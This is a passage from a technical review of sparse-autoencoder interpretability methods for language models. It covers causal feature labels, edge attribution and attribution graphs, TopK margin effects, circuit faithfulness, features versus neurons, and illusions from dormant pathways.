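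A last control used synthetic data with 500 known directions in 64 dimensions, 50 of them causal. In 24 training runs at eight widths, the dictionaries recovered none of the 50, even when a cosine similarity of 0.3 was enough for a match. That is suspiciously low, because 100 random directions in 64 dimensions would match about half of the 50 at that level by chance. Either very few features were eligible for matching or something went wrong in the test, so this control provides little evidence about whether causal labels identify true causal directions in dictionaries generally.

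In these seven dictionaries, with L0 held fixed and at thresholds near or above the original, the number of causal features grew more slowly than the number of firing features. The experiment doesn't show how many causal directions the layer has, or that the additional features have no effect.

### When a matching direction has no effect

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) studied the opposite problem, in which a dictionary contains the right direction but the feature has no causal effect. Bal used a small artificial model that compresses 32 known properties into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. For each of the 22, Bal found the feature with the most similar direction, ignoring sign, and called the property recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90. Bal then presented the property on its own and set the matching feature to zero.

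A good dictionary recovered all 22 properties, but the features matching two of them never fired, so removing those features had no effect. In a deliberately poor dictionary, this happened for 17 of the 22. That 77% is the share of all 22 matches, most of which were below the 0.90 bar for recovery, although the abstract presents it as the share of recovered properties without a causal effect. When Bal repeated the experiment with a fully reproducible training procedure, 2 of 22 recovered properties had no causal effect in the good dictionary, and 3 of 18 had none in the poor one.

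The two failures in the good dictionary had similarities above 0.999. In each case, the model had stored two properties in opposite directions along one line. The dictionary learned one feature for the line, and that feature fired for only one property because activations can't be negative. Zero ablation had no effect on the other property, but steering with a negative multiple of the feature's direction changed it strongly and specifically. For that property, the feature would therefore be labeled causal under steering but not under ablation.

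Bal also ran the audit on a published GPT-2 dictionary, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. Only 7 concepts had a matching feature, even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those 7 features never fired for its concept. This shows that the problem can occur in a real model, but not how common it is, because one in seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to 58%.

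### Do the labels describe the model?

The strongest argument that the labels describe the model is that each score measures how the model responds to a specific change. Zero ablation removes one particular vector from the activation, and someone who had found the same vector by another method would measure the same effect on the metric. The stability results also suggest that much of what dictionaries find comes from the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features mostly disappeared.

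Causal labels depend on the dictionary because it determines which vectors are tested and how long those vectors are. Feature splitting, absorption or training with a new seed can change both. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Song and colleagues are more optimistic about making dictionaries agree, but warn that consistent features can still give a wrong explanation.

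Which view is right depends on the claim. "Removing this vector lowers the metric by 0.3 on these prompts" describes only the model. "This layer has 328 causal features" and "no feature for the first letter is causal" describe both the model and the dictionary. The last claim is the riskiest because absorption can make it false even when every individual score is correct.

Researchers can make the labels depend less on the dictionary by adding up the signed scores of features with similar directions before applying the threshold. In the example with uppercase and lowercase L, this restores the effect of 0.12. The method needs a rule for deciding which features are similar enough, and it would miss absorption, where the features involved can point in quite different directions. Researchers can check the dependence more directly by training a second dictionary with another seed and repeating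 the labelling. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. For causal labels, the more useful number would be the share of causal features whose closest match in the second dictionary is also causal.

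## How are connections between features measured?

To find how causal features work together, researchers need scores for the edges between features as well as for the features themselves. For example, in the circuit that Marks and colleagues found for agreement across a relative clause, early features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and later features promote the matching verb. Two pathways connect them. One promotes matching verb forms in general, and the other carries the subject's number to the end of the clause with the help of features that detect where a relative clause begins.

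### Edge scores

An edge score estimates how much an upstream feature u affects the metric through one downstream feature d. Measuring the exact effect would take two patched runs. In the first, the experimenter patches u and records the value that d takes. In the second, the experimenter sets only d to that value, leaves u alone and records the metric. Marks and colleagues estimate the result from gradients:

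edge(u → d) = ∂m/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u′ − u)

where u′ is the replacement value. Suppose the patch raises u by 2, d rises by 0.5 for each unit of u, and the metric rises by 0.3 for each unit of d. The edge score is 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.30.

This formula is enough when nothing in the graph stands between the two features, as when u is in the residual stream and d is in the output of the MLP that reads it. Between the residual streams of neighbouring layers, the effect can also pass through the attention or MLP features in between, which have edges of their own. Marks and colleagues therefore subtract the indirect routes:

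edge(u → d) = ∂m/∂d · (∂d/∂u − Σₖ ∂d/∂k · ∂k/∂u) · (u′ − u)

where k runs over the nodes in between. In the example, suppose an MLP feature k rises by 0.4 for each unit of u and raises d by 0.5 for each unit of its own. This route accounts for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the 0.5, so the direct edge from u to d scores 0.3 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.18. The edge from u to k scores 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.12. Together they make 0.30, which is u's whole score if it has no other routes to the output. Without the subtraction, they would add up to 0.42.

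The subtraction is simple in Pythia because a layer's attention output doesn't affect the MLP in the same layer. In a model where it does, the printed formula would subtract the path through both attention and the MLP twice if each gradient includes every path.

Measuring edges takes more computation than measuring nodes because each downstream node needs its own backward pass. An SAE error is a vector with hundreds of entries, and differentiating each entry separately would take hundreds of passes. Marks and colleagues need only the error's effect on the metric, so they take the dot product of the error with the metric's gradient, held constant, and differentiate that single number.

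Edges also need a threshold. For the agreement circuits and the numbered lists, the edge threshold is a tenth of the node threshold (for example, 0.01 when the node threshold is 0.1). For predicting "to" before an infinitive, the edge threshold is 0.001 and the node threshold is 0.25, so the density of that graph isn't comparable with the others.

### Graphs built on transcoders

The measured strength of an edge that passes through an MLP applies to one prompt, or to an average over several, because the gradient ∂d/∂u depends on the state of the MLP's neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. Patching on that input doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish-surname feature sometimes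 fires without activating it.

Their solution is a transcoder, which has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so its sparse features replace the MLP's computation. If feature i has activation fᵢ and decoder direction vᵢ, and feature j in a later layer has the encoder vector eⱼ, the direct contribution of i to j at the same token is

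fᵢ × (vᵢ · eⱼ)

Only the first factor depends on the prompt. If vᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ = (1, 0.5), the second factor is 1.0 on every input, so an activation of 2 for feature i adds 2.0 to the number from which j's activation is computed. Researchers can calculate which tokens would activate a feature without running any text, by multiplying its encoder vector by the token embeddings. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". In a blind comparison, transcoder features were about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features (41 of 50 were interpretable, against 38 of 50).

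A feature affects other tokens through attention heads. How much one token attends to another depends nonlinearly on the prompt, but once these attention weights are fixed, a head copies information linearly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on one prompt. Each feature's value before its activation function is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The paper calls the result an attribution graph and builds such graphs for an 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its features can write to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Simpler transcoders that each cover one layer also work, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders of this kind with 163,840 features.

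The connection measurements are exact for the substitute model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with their largest transcoder, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each graph, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed on that prompt, as error nodes. This makes the outputs match, but the two models may still compute them by different mechanisms. To test whether the mechanisms match, they perturbed features and found that the effects mostly agreed qualitatively with the graphs. The error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what the errors depend on.

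Fixing the attention weights also leaves out any effect a feature has on where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues trace how the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect it mainly affects attention. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) recovers some of this effect by splitting an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens. For example, when "Web" appears again after an earlier "WebM", one head attends to the earlier "M" largely because a feature for "Web" pairs with a feature that marks the token after "Web".

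Ge and colleagues also point out that although each edge is linear, an effect over two or more edges may not be, because each feature passes its pre-activation value through a ReLU. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) holds the ReLUs fixed as well, which makes the whole graph linear around one prompt. The public package *circuit-tracer* computes edges only from features that are active on the prompt. These graphs are reliable for changes that don't alter which features are active.

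### When the active features change

A feature's score on the output doesn't depend on which features are active in later layers, because the pass-through gradient bypasses the later dictionaries. But an edge ends at the activation of a downstream feature, which the downstream encoder recomputes after the intervention, applying its selection rule again.

With a TopK dictionary, a small change in the downstream activation can switch which features are active. Suppose the downstream activation vector is (1.00, 0.98), each of two features reads and writes one coordinate, and the dictionary keeps only the larger value. The first feature is active at 1.00, and the 0.98 goes into the SAE error. If an upstream intervention lowers the first coordinate to 0.95, the second feature becomes active at 0.98 and the first drops to zero, although the vector has moved by only 0.05.

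| | Feature activations | SAE error | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1.00, 0) | (0, 0.98) | (1.00, 0.98) |
| After | (0, 0.98) | (0.95, 0) | (0.95, 0.98) |

A gradient taken before the intervention predicts that the first feature falls to 0.95 and the second stays at zero. This prediction misses nearly all of the change in the feature activations.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often changing one feature changes which features are active in the next layer. The study uses five public pairs of TopK dictionaries on small Pythia models, each covering two consecutive layers. Li set every active upstream feature to zero, one at a time, at 512 positions in ordinary text. This changed the set of active features in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left the set accounted for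 73–84% of the squared change in activations, on average. The activations of these features typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as their values before TopK selection did. Reducing a feature by a tenth, instead of setting it to zero, changed the set in 19–25% of cases.

The changes are so common because many inactive features are close to the cutoff, which is the smallest raw number that TopK keeps. Li defines a feature's margin as how far its raw number must move, with the others fixed, before the feature becomes active or inactive. At a typical position, the margin of the nearest inactive feature was between 0.008 and 0.018, and removing a feature can easily shift a raw number by more than that.

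### Predicting the new set of active features

Li calls the usual prediction the standard graph. It estimates how each downstream feature's raw number will change but applies the estimates only to features that were already active. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the estimated change to every feature's raw number, including those of inactive features, and then applies the TopK rule again. The margin graph's prediction is exact if the layer between the two dictionaries responds linearly to the intervention.

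The next table shows the median error for the main TopK pair, at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, and for a pair of ReLU dictionaries at the same layers of a closely related model. Each error is divided by the size of the true change in feature activations, so predicting no change gives an error of 1.

| Upstream feature | TopK, standard | TopK, margin | ReLU, standard | ReLU, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
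| Set to zero | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| Halved | 0.702 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| Reduced by a tenth | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The margin graph also predicts which features enter. Across the five TopK pairs, 80–90% of the features it predicted would enter did, and it correctly predicted 82–92% of the features that entered. It needs both a feature's distance from the cutoff and its predicted increase. On the main pair, picking the inactive features nearest the cutoff was right 43% of the time, and picking those with the largest predicted increase was right less than 3% of the time.

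The margin graph's advantage over the standard graph shrinks when several features change together, because the linear estimate gets worse. When Li removed all 16 active features at a position of the main pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly above the standard graph's 0.631. On a graphics processor, recomputing the layer exactly for 48 interventions took 2.9 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 for the margin graph. Recomputing the layer is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to know which features become active.

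In the ReLU pair of dictionaries, removing a feature switched at least one downstream feature on or off in 69% of cases, nearly as often as in the TopK pair. But those downstream features accounted for only 5% of the squared change. A ReLU feature grows gradually from zero as its raw number rises, whereas a TopK feature jumps from zero to about the cutoff. The two pairs also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the activation rule, but the difference in rules is enough to explain the jump. The ReLU pair has the same width and amount of training text as the dictionaries in the agreement study, so this problem should have little effect on that study's edges. JumpReLU features, which Ameisen and colleagues use, also jump when they cross their thresholds, though turning one on doesn't turn another off. Li didn't measure how much this matters.

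### Better activations, worse output predictions

Li tested whether more accurate feature activations give more accurate predictions of the output, using 200 subject-verb agreement prompts in which a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between the subject and the verb. For each intervention on a layer-3 feature, Li patched the predicted layer-4 activations into the model and left the SAE error unchanged. Li then compared the resulting change in the logit difference between the two verb forms with the true change. The averages below cover the 4,893 interventions whose true effect was large enough to include.

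| Layer-4 feature activations patched in | Mean error, in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus random extra features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact activations | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

Both the margin graph and the exact activations did worse than predicting no change, so the fault is mostly in the patch, which leaves the SAE error at its old value. When one feature replaces another, the features' combined contribution to the activation vector changes more than the vector itself does. On the TopK pairs, it typically changed 1.25 to 1.72 times as much. Inside the model, a change in the SAE error cancels the excess.

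The two-coordinate example shows the same thing. Suppose the metric is the first coordinate, so the true effect is −0.05. The standard graph's activations, (0.95, 0), plus the old error, (0, 0.98), give (0.95, 0.98), which is exactly right. The correct new activations, (0, 0.98), plus the old error give (0, 1.96), which counts the second coordinate twice and makes the predicted effect −1.00. Double counting may also explain why adding the margin graph's entering features to the standard graph produced a larger error than adding random ones (0.247 against 0.185).

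If the patch also updated the error so that the whole vector moved by the predicted amount, both graphs would give the same output prediction, because they start from the same estimate of that movement. Li's result is therefore a reason not to treat feature activations as a complete description of the layer, but not a reason to distrust the margin graph's list of active features. The graphs of Marks and colleagues are less affected by this problem because their SAE errors have incoming edges and can carry the rest of the change.

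The error from this omission accumulates over several layers. Li predicted activations two layers downstream by converting the predicted middle-layer features back into a vector and passing that vector on. The median error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. It fell to 0.053 when Li estimated how the residual stream moves through both layers and applied the last dictionary only at the end.

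The output test covers one pair of dictionaries, one task and interventions at the last token. Li had planned a second task, repeating a pattern from earlier in the prompt, but dropped it because the model succeeded on only 44% of the trial prompts.

### Comparing graphs from different seeds

Cutoffs also make graphs from different training runs look less alike. Li trained TopK dictionaries for the same two layers from six random seeds. Each dictionary had 16,384 features, with 32 active at a time. To translate one seed's graph into another's, Li wrote each feature's decoder direction as a combination of at most 32 directions from the other dictionary, and did the same for the encoder vectors. Li then measured the share of the original graph's squared edge weights that the translation reproduced.

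This share was 57% for the whole graph, compared with 22% when each feature could match only one counterpart. Random combinations of the same size reproduced less than 1%, so the freedom to combine features doesn't explain the result. For edges between features active in the first dictionary, the share was 85% when the translation could use every feature in the second dictionary, but 47% when it could use only the active ones, which are the features an attribution graph normally includes.

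Most of the loss came from features below the cutoff. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. Li describes the closest features as just below the cutoff, but they number about 1,600, 50 times as many as are active. Two attribution graphs that share few edges may therefore describe much the same computation, though revealing the similarity can require restoring many inactive features.

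### Features that matter only after an intervention

Suppose feature B is inactive on a prompt but becomes active when a researcher removes feature A. If the replacement value is zero, B's attribution score is also zero, and an attribution graph for the prompt doesn't include B. Both methods therefore miss B, even if it takes over A's role once A is removed.

The remedy, as with other backup components, is to remove A first and then ablate each feature that has become active. The SAE error has to stay at its value after A's removal rather than its original value.

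A large effect still doesn't prove that B took over. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the metric is the second coordinate. After the intervention, removing the second feature lowers the metric by 0.98. But that coordinate was also 0.98 before the intervention, and the model was already using it as part of the SAE error, so only the division between features and error has changed.

B's raw number helps distinguish the two cases. If it was just below the cutoff and barely moved, B probably entered because of the dictionary's selection rule. If it rose substantially, the model is representing more of what B responds to, as expected of a real backup. Researchers who study backup features with TopK dictionaries should therefore save the raw numbers of inactive features, which standard attribution graphs discard.

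## Do the labelled features explain the behaviour?

An explanation of a behaviour describes a set of features working together, so it can be poor even if the causal label on each feature is correct. The set may leave out too much, or it may behave differently once the rest of the model is disabled. On subject–verb agreement, small sets of features reproduce most of the behaviour as long as the SAE errors are also kept. Harder tasks in larger models seem to need more features, and researchers disagree about whether features are better units than neurons.

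### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues run the model with every node outside C set to its mean over the task's prompts, using a separate mean for each token position. Let m(C) be the average metric in these runs, m(M) the average for the full model, and m(∅) the average when every node is ablated. Then

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the three averages are 1.6, 3.0 and 0.2, the faithfulness is (1.6 − 0.2)/(3.0 − 0.2) = 0.5. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out features that work against the behaviour.

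Completeness measures whether the circuit has missed anything important. It applies the faithfulness formula to the circuit's complement, everything outside C, so the ideal score is 0. In the earlier example of two redundant features, where m = min(1, f₁ + f₂), a circuit that contains only f₁ has a faithfulness of 1 under zero ablation. Its complement, f₂, also scores 1, which shows that the circuit has missed an important feature.

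Both measures compare averages, so errors on different prompts can cancel. Suppose the metric is 2 on each of two prompts in the full model and 0 when everything is ablated. A circuit that gives 4 on one prompt and 0 on the other has a faithfulness of 1, although it is wrong on both.

The replacement value also affects which features the circuit needs. Under mean ablation, the nodes outside the circuit still supply whatever is the same on every prompt, such as the information that a verb should come next, so the circuit needs only the features that vary between prompts. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to supply the constant information as well.

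### The results on subject–verb agreement

Marks and colleagues varied the threshold and measured faithfulness on held-out prompts. Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

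The hand-annotated 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21, so it reproduces only about a fifth of the model's performance on agreement across a relative clause. The figure of fewer than 100 nodes doesn't seem to hold for this form of the task.

The evaluation also starts at layer 2, which leaves the embeddings and the first two layers running normally. Marks and colleagues chose this because early features often respond to particular words, such as "teacher", and the held-out prompts may use others, such as "athlete". The choice is sensible, but it means the scores don't test the beginning of the explanation, where embedding features detect whether the subject is singular or plural.

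### How much the SAE errors contribute

Each SAE error counts as one node in these circuits, even though it is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues warn that this makes comparisons between error nodes and neurons unfair, so they repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how much performance the features could restore, however many were included. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage.

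Counting nodes can favour a bad dictionary. If a dictionary's features never fire, the error contains the whole activation vector apart from the bias. A circuit with one error node for each place and token would then be perfectly faithful without containing any features. The share of the total effect that passes through error nodes is more informative. Marks and colleagues generally found that this share was smaller with better dictionaries.

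The removal test is stronger evidence for the features, because ablating a few of them eliminated the behaviour even though all the SAE errors stayed in place. The errors therefore did not carry enough of the agreement information to sustain the behaviour by themselves.

Errors can be much larger in other models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that, on its task prompts, the dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22.

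### Accurate labels can still make a poor set

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares ways of selecting a circuit. To avoid depending on one threshold, it measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. One score is the area between the resulting curve and a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. The other is the area under the curve, which rewards high performance even when a circuit outperforms the full model.

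The table shows the first score on name completion. The units are connections between attention heads and MLPs, so the results may not apply directly to features.

| How the connections were selected | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact effect of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients, interpolating activations | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| A mask trained on all connections together | 0.03 | 0.03 |

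In Qwen, measuring effects exactly, by ablating one connection at a time, gave a much worse circuit than approximating them. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they used fewer examples for exact patching, which is slow, and because the effects of single ablations may not predict the effect of ablating many connections together. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because integrated gradients also score each connection separately. However, integrated gradients can use gradients from runs in which many components have changed at once, which is closer to ablating everything outside a circuit.

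*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well for finding circuits.

Keeping only the features that recur across prompts can miss the ones that produce the behaviour. For name completion in Gemma 2 2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found 256 features that were among the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. Ablating them left the model's accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% instead reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. The paper concludes that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Some of the difference may arise because the second ablation removed more features, since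 the top 10% on a single prompt contained roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features across the paper's tasks.

### A practical test on a classifier

A set of features can be useful without explaining all of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On balanced data, its predictions matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession only 61.9%.

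The classifier's circuit contained 67 features. Marks and colleagues looked at the text that activated each feature and the words it promoted, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. The last column of the table gives the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
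| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The features people chose matched or beat those chosen by an automatic method with access to the balanced labels, so the feature descriptions were informative. Marks and colleagues abandoned the corresponding test with neurons because they could interpret almost no neurons. The comparison in the table removes equal numbers of neurons and features, which is less fair to neurons because a behaviour may be spread over more neurons than features.

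This experiment shows that the removed features carried much of the gender signal, but not that the remaining 12 explain how the classifier recognises a profession.

### Larger models and harder tasks

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, adapted the method to Gemma 1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. Their prompts give a few examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small", for the model to continue. They grouped tokens by role (input, arrow, output and so on) and made one node for each feature in each role. They changed the metric to cover all the example pairs except the first, because the features that mattered most for the last pair often just copied from earlier ones.

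Circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6, and breaking the behaviour required ablating several hundred features. The circuits were mostly specific to their tasks. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ablated a task's top nodes until its faithfulness fell to 0.3, this mainly harmed that task and closely related ones, such as other translation tasks.

People can also follow the circuits' structure. Some features detect which task an example has just demonstrated and are active almost only on output words such as "cold". Others are active mainly on the arrow and promote the right kind of answer. Ablating the first kind reduced the activations of the second, although the connection was weak for two of the tasks.

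The 500-node figure isn't directly comparable with the fewer than 100 for agreement. Kharlapenko and colleagues used zero ablation, which requires the circuit to do more, but each of their nodes covers a feature at every token with the same role. They also searched only the last 8 of the model's 18 layers, partly because the estimated effects were less accurate in earlier ones. When they restricted the ablation to layers 11 and 12, about 10 to 60 nodes were enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.6. The number of features needed therefore depends heavily on how much of the model still runs normally.

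Larger models also need more dictionaries. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so three dictionaries per layer come to 126. An approach that takes less compute is to use a few residual stream dictionaries, spaced several layers apart, and train a mask that selects a set of their features together. Fewer errors accumulate, so it is easier to leave out error nodes. But such a circuit shows only what information is present at a few points, not how the model computed it. In the extreme case, a dictionary at the last layer could reproduce the output and reveal almost nothing about the mechanism. The mask might also select features that can produce the behaviour but the intact model doesn't rely on, so high faithfulness isn't enough to show that the features explain the behaviour.

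### Do the features form a readable chain?

A faithful circuit can still be impossible to follow. On the forum LessWrong, David describes trying to use the algorithm of Marks and colleagues to explain how GPT-2 small continues five everyday prompts. For each prompt, David examined the feature with the largest contribution just before the output.

| Prompt | Model's top next token | What the feature promoted |
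|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ) | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | Jordan | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | Again | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | question | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | hello | Code |

David counts only the first and fourth as successes. Even for those two, the most strongly connected earlier features either had no clear meaning or responded to casual exclamations. David concludes that features from separate layers can't be combined into full explanations, and that dictionaries probably have to span several layers, as Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders do.

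This is thin evidence for such a broad conclusion. It comes from five prompts and one final feature for each, with no measure of faithfulness and no test of a cross-layer dictionary on the same prompts. Looking at a single feature is a strict test, because a feature for surnames of people named Michael and one for basketball could together explain "Jordan". The complaint about the connections is harder to dismiss, since faithfulness doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the circuit. The agreement and in-context learning studies found readable chains, but on templated tasks and only for selected parts of the model.

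### Features or neurons?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that the earlier comparison used the wrong neurons. Marks and colleagues used the coordinates of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, rather than the outputs of the nonlinear function inside each MLP. That function's outputs are more likely to be individually meaningful because it computes each one separately.

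On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of these inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. They were still somewhat larger than feature circuits when scored with integrated gradients. Relevance patching closed this gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The feature circuits could include SAE errors, so they were not at a disadvantage in that respect. The large advantage of feature circuits in the original study therefore came at least partly from a weak baseline.

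In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits in Gemma 2 2B averaged 226 features or 2,242 neurons. Ablating either kind caused similar damage, which was similarly specific to the circuit's own task. This shows that a few hundred features can matter as much as a couple of thousand neurons, but much of the difference in size comes from the selection rule. On each prompt, the rule takes the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons, but only the top 10% of features with a nonzero score, of which there were 10,700 to 31,100. The neuron selections are therefore about 8 to 22 times larger from the start. A fair test would also ablate the top 226 neurons.

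Mueller and colleagues instead test how well features isolate a concept that the researcher has specified in advance. For example, the concept might be the position of the right answer, which a model may work out before answering a multiple-choice question. They swap the values of the units selected for that concept between two prompts and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Averaged over layers, features scored 1 to 14 percentage points below ordinary coordinates selected by the same method in all 16 comparisons. A supervised method that learns a direction for each concept usually did best.

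These coordinates are mostly from the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special status, so it is surprising that features did no better. One possible reason is that the accuracy score doesn't penalise a method for using many coordinates. The test also doesn't measure a dictionary's ability to suggest concepts nobody has specified, which is one of its main attractions and which the classifier experiment depended on.

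*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found 257 neurons with high scores for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, then manually selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their supposed roles. The paper acknowledges that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Features may therefore remain easier to understand than neurons, even if they don't give smaller circuits. However, neurons need no extra training and leave no SAE error.

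### Effects through dormant pathways

A patch can also produce the expected output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this happens when a patch replaces only the component of an activation vector along one direction.

Suppose the activation vector has two coordinates and the metric equals the second. The first coordinate differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model reads it, so its direction is disconnected. The second coordinate is zero on both prompts, so its direction is dormant: it could affect the output but normally doesn't. Let the original activation be (0, 0) and the contrasting one (1, 0). Patching along v = (1, 1)/√2 gives

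(0, 0) + (1/√2) v = (0.5, 0.5)

The metric rises from 0 to 0.5, although it is 0 on both prompts and replacing the whole vector would leave it at 0.

The same thing can happen with dictionary features. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both are inactive on the original prompt and have an activation of 1/√2 on the contrasting prompt. Their attribution patching scores are +0.5 and −0.5, and both are exact. With a threshold of 0.1, both features count as causal, even though this layer contributes nothing to the difference between the outputs.

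Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind inside an MLP of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. Patching it reduced the difference between the logits of the two names by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. They argue that such directions are likely to exist in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. GPT-2 small's MLPs convert 3,072 neuron values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space are disconnected from the MLP's output.

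Dictionaries trained on MLP outputs or the residual stream avoid that source of disconnected directions, and Makelov and colleagues consider residual stream patches less prone to the illusion. They also found their MLP direction by searching for the largest effect on the model's output, whereas dictionary training does not use the model's output. But picking the highest-scoring features from hundreds of thousands is a milder search of the same kind.

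One check is to compare a feature's effect with the effect of replacing the whole activation vector at the same place. Attribution patching can estimate the whole-vector effect by adding the scores of the features and the SAE error. Large positive and negative scores that nearly cancel may indicate an illusion, but they don't prove one, since later layers may use the two signals separately. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues validated as genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state, and cites a reply arguing that such effects can still be meaningful.

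A more specific check is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch again. In the example, this leaves (0, 1), along which the two prompts don't differ, so the effect disappears. A direction that the model uses would keep its effect. The check is straightforward inside an MLP, where a single matrix determines which directions are disconnected, but harder in the residual stream, where many later components take the vector as input.

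Checking that the patch has a normal size doesn't help because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* notes, a patch along one direction never moves the activation further than replacing the whole vector would. In the example, the patch moves the activation by 0.71, while replacing the whole vector moves it by 1.

Lamsiyah and colleagues count tests of alternative pathways and of dependencies within a circuit among the stronger evidence that a feature plays a role in a mechanism. One such test for a feature circuit is to patch an early feature and check whether the later features take the values they have on the contrasting prompt. If the answer changes but the later features don't take those values, the patch is probably affecting the output through another route.
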